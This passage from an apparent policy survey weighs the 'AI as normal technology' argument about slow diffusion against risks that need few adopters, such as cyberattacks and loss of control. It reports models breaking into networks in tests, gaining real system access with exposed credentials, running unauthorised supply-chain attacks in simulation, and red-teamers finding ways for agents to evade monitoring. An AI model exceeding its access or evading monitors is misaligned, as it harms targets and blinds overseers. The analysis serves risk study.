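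Safety is one limit on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, because complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It also used doctors' antibiotic prescriptions to make its predictions, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones doctors had already found.

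AI products also have to learn from real-world use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not risk crashes to train them. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

Organisations that adopt a new technology then have to change to benefit from it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

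Narayanan and Kapoor add that tests of AI exaggerate its usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a case. They also thought AI's effect on professional programming was modest. That view is now out of date, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Those laboratories, however, are unusually eager to adopt it.

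In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They think many of the limits on the effects of such AI come from the organisations and rules that govern its use.

### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity

Because AI spreads as software, an office with computers can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas factories needed wiring and new motors before they could use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a product is different from using it, since people have to change their habits. They point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

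Their reply is right about first-time users but less convincing about existing ones. A factory had to buy and install a better motor, whereas a company that already uses AI may get a better model through the same program without making a new decision. Improvements in capability can therefore raise productivity even if adoption does not grow.

AI can also help with its own adoption. Programming agents can connect old computer systems, convert records and write instructions for staff. Some firms already use AI to build software they would otherwise have bought. This should shorten the technical part of the adoption lag, but it will do less to reduce delays caused by legal liability, professional licences or managers who do not want to change.

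The most important reply is that AI might replace workers without firms having to reorganise first. A company that hires a remote accountant does not redesign its offices. If AI could do the accountant's whole job, reading the same emails and using the same software, the company could give it the work. Electric motors could not take over whole jobs in this way because they supplied power but not judgement.

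Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the accountant also knows things about the company that nobody has written down. But a new human accountant learns these within months, from colleagues and experience. An AI that could not learn them would not yet be as reliable as a professional, so it would lack the capability as the survey defines it. Part of their case for slow diffusion is therefore a prediction that AI will remain worse than people at learning on the job. If AI catches up, that part of the lag should shrink.

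A related question is how much experience AI needs in each new field. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the claim that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It reports the counterargument that an AI with very advanced skills in one field might develop general abilities and learn other fields with little feedback. That would weaken the comparison with self-driving cars, but dangerous products would still need testing.

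*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that a gradual transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it does not contradict the forecast of slow diffusion.

### Evidence from jobs and productivity

If AI is replacing workers on a large scale, employment should fall first in the jobs it does best. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found some sign of this in 2025. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, as Karger and colleagues report. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not closely linked to firms' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused it. A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in exposed American industries had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen. Together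 these results are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

There is better evidence on how much time AI saves workers than on how it affects productivity across the economy. According to the FRED Blog, AI assisted 6.3 per cent of working hours in spring 2026 and saved 2.2 per cent. These figures imply that, for every 100 hours worked, tasks that would have taken 8.5 hours without AI took 6.3, a saving of 26 per cent. That is close to the 27 per cent Acemoglu assumed. But workers were already using AI for nearly twice as much work as the 4.6 per cent of tasks he expected firms to automate in ten years.

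By his formula, those savings would raise productivity by about 1.3 per cent, already more than the 0.71 per cent he forecast over ten years. Better AI probably explains part of the difference, because his estimate of the tasks AI could affect came from research on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Wider use also explains some of it. The comparison is rough, since workers may overestimate the time they save and may not use all of that time to produce more.

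In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 80 per cent of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to add 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. That annual rate is several times Acemoglu's forecast but less than a fifth of the lowest insider forecasts.

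## AI dangers that need few adopters

AI cannot transform an economy unless many firms use it, just as supersonic airliners could not have replaced ordinary jets unless many airlines bought them. But some of the forecast dangers of AI require only one user. A company could use AI to speed up its own research, a criminal group could use it to attack computers, or a developer could lose control of it.

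The AI Futures Project uses this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, and argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In its own forecast, the most important users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

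### The odds when one user is enough

In the two-factor formula, the second factor is the chance of adoption if the technology works. Suppose *n* groups could use it, each has a chance *q* of doing so, and they decide independently. If the forecast needs only one of them, the second factor is:

P(at least one adopts) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose 50 groups could use an AI system to cause harm, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 64 per cent, even though a product that only 2 per cent of customers wanted would fail commercially. If only five groups had access, the chance would be 10 per cent, so limiting access can still greatly reduce the risk.

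Attackers also avoid several of the obstacles that slow ordinary adoption. A criminal can profit from a tool that fails two times in three, even though a hospital cannot rely on a program that misses two thirds of sepsis cases. Criminals also ignore licences and liability. A government may pay far more for a technology than the alternative costs, as the US Navy did for nuclear submarines.

| Outcome | Who must use AI | Brakes that remain |
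|---|---|---|
| Much faster AI research | One laboratory | Experiments, chips, electricity |
| Major cyberattack | One criminal group or state | Developers' safeguards, the target's defences |
| Biological attack | One group or state | Materials, equipment, practical skill |
| Loss of control | One organisation that gives a system wide access | Testing, monitoring, limits on access |

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker can cause harm without the slow organisational changes that a business needs. They were replying to the journalist Thompson, who accepts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI will change jobs slowly but worries that it will become dangerous quickly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that their economic argument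 rests on slow diffusion and their safety argument on the ability to control AI, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. *AI is Not Normal Technology* judges them closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035 but wrong about catastrophic risks.

### AI research inside a laboratory

The first danger begins when a laboratory builds a system that is good at AI research and uses it to develop the next system, which does the research faster still. After several rounds, the laboratory could have a system far more capable than any its competitors or regulators have seen. No customer has to buy anything, the staff already know how to use AI, and few rules cover how they use it internally.

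The first step is well under way, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. OpenAI could also put its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem without waiting for other organisations to adopt them.

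AI can write a large share of the code for a research project without speeding up the project by as much. Suppose half the project's time goes on programming and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if the programming took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

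Chips and electricity set similar limits. Larger experiments need more of both, and chip factories and power stations take years to build, however good the laboratory's software is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Progress may therefore grow more slowly than the amount of research. They expect AI to keep taking on more AI research gradually, rather than to take it over suddenly.

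AI might loosen some of these limits. Second Thoughts describes a scenario in which AI researchers watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early, freeing chips for better ones. If this halved the time spent on experiments in the example, the project would run 3.3 times faster instead of 1.8. The AI Futures Project also accepts that progress would be gradual, but replies that exponential growth is gradual too and can still be extremely fast.

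Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that capability differs from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, so a highly capable system that nobody uses has no power. The AI Futures Project answers that the laboratory would use the system itself, for example to persuade officials to cut red tape. This answer assumes a system so capable that institutions could not resist it, which is the point in dispute. A more convincing answer is that a government could be the first user. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

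### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI can break into computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. A model had first beaten a smaller, weakly defended network only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

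The result is better evidence of the models' capability than of what criminals can do now. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A criminal using the public version would face the safeguards, and a well-run company would have defenders.

Safeguards offer less protection once people can download similar models and run them privately. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, on 70 tasks, downloadable models were four to five months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. They were further behind on simulated networks. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

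Attackers have begun to adopt AI quickly, though so far for familiar kinds of attack. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access, and they exploited no new weaknesses.

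Defenders also adopt AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this often favours them, because they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attack. The evidence for this is good. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of the most advanced models in defending public bodies.

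Finding a software weakness does not protect a hospital until the hospital installs the fix. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Slow adoption makes mass unemployment less likely, but it also makes cyberattacks more dangerous, because the schools, hospitals and power companies that most need protection are often slow to adopt new technology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer to whether it will favour attack or defence.

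Biological attacks face more physical obstacles than cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can make the materials harder to get by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous substances, whether or not the attacker uses AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI only has to lower the skill required for a few motivated people to become dangerous, and that even perfect safeguards on public models would not stop a state. Physical controls would also do less to stop a state with its own laboratories, but they should still make the lag longer than for cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer.

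In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. On AISI's 70 tasks, the buffer was less than six months.

### Loss of control

Developers lose control of an AI system if it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. For this to end in catastrophe, the system must be able to carry out long plans and must pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it. It must also have access to important computers, money or equipment, and people must fail to stop it in time. Of these four conditions, only access depends on adoption, and a single organisation can provide it.

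*AI as Normal Technology* argues that ordinary caution would prevent this. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Organisations can also monitor a system, limit its access to what its task requires, and fit automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They consider deception by AI a serious engineering problem, but one that better AI can help solve.

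A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early trials. Events in 2026 also weaken the claim that systems must prove themselves before they get access to anything important. Martin reports that models from four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gained access to real computer systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. No customer had adopted these models for that work. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

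Monitoring inside laboratories has had gaps as well. In "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (October 2026), the evaluation group METR described a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error.

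None of these failures was a catastrophe, and the organisations learned from them. AISI changed the security of its tests, and OpenAI now monitors those training runs for its most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt this way, but it works only if the early failures are small. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable AI. It adds that giving defenders more AI does not help if that AI is misaligned too.

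### Bans and pauses

Politics helped keep supersonic airliners off routes over land, and it could also stop some forms of AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026) reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature.

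In November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (November 2026). The case has not been decided.

A successful ban on a system could turn forecasts of it into either capability errors or deployment errors. If the ban stopped companies from building the system, the forecasts would be capability errors with a political cause, like those for the American supersonic airliner, whose funding Congress withdrew. If a company had built the system but the law prevented its use, they would be deployment errors.

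Some of these dangers are easier to ban because they need few adopters. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, and their data centres are hard to hide, so a government can tell whom to regulate. But an American law would not bind a foreign laboratory, and criminals would ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nuclear controls worked partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the techniques for building AI are widely known. They think limits on who may have powerful AI would delay its spread by a few months at most and would have to become steadily harsher. The AI Futures Project replies that the largest companies will reach dangerous capabilities first, so regulating them or agreeing international limits would address the most urgent risk.

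Forecasts of danger can also prompt people to prevent it. In November the head of the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) combines the warning with a call for urgent investment. If no such attack comes, either the warning was wrong or organisations acted on it.

Suppose a forecaster gives an attack a 40 per cent chance without new defences and a 10 per cent chance with them, while a sceptic says 5 per cent in either case. If organisations build the defences and no attack comes, the result hardly helps to decide who was right, because the forecaster had given it a 90 per cent chance and the sceptic 95 per cent. If they build nothing and no attack comes, the result is stronger evidence for the sceptic, because the forecaster had given it only a 60 per cent chance. Forecasters should therefore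 state both probabilities in advance, as a conditional forecast. Otherwise they can always say that their warning worked, much as supporters of a failed project can say that it needed more money.

### Preparing for the wrong date

Someone preparing for these dangers can be wrong about when the capability will arrive or how quickly people will use it. For example, a hypothetical hospital group needs five years to replace its old computer systems. Its planner expects AI to be capable of a certain attack in 2035 and criminals to take ten years to adopt it, so she plans to start work in 2040, five years before she expects attacks. She will start sooner if the capability arrives early, and at once if attacks begin.

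| What happens | Capability | Attacks begin | Work starts | Defences ready | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she expected | 2035 | 2045 | 2040 | 2045 | 0 |
| Capability comes five years early | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2040 | 0 |
| Criminals adopt it in one year | 2035 | 2036 | 2036 | 2041 | 5 |
| Both | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 | 2036 | 5 |

Her mistake about capability does no harm, because she still has ten years to respond after the demonstration, but her mistake about adoption leaves the hospitals exposed for five years. Waiting for a demonstration is safe only if adoption then takes at least as long as preparation.

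If she expects criminals to need only one year to start using the capability, her plan depends heavily on when it arrives. To be ready for attacks in 2036, she must start in 2031, four years before she expects the capability to exist. If it arrives in 2030 instead, the hospitals will be exposed for four years even if she starts that day. She may also learn of it late, because laboratories do not release all their strongest models.

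Preparing too early also has drawbacks, which depend on the measure. Replacing old hospital computers protects patients' records from human attackers even if the AI never arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies of this kind "no regret" and recommend them for that reason. Restrictions on technology can do much more harm. The US government once tried to limit access to encryption because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Overestimating the danger of AI could deprive the public of similar benefits, though people could die if the danger is underestimated.
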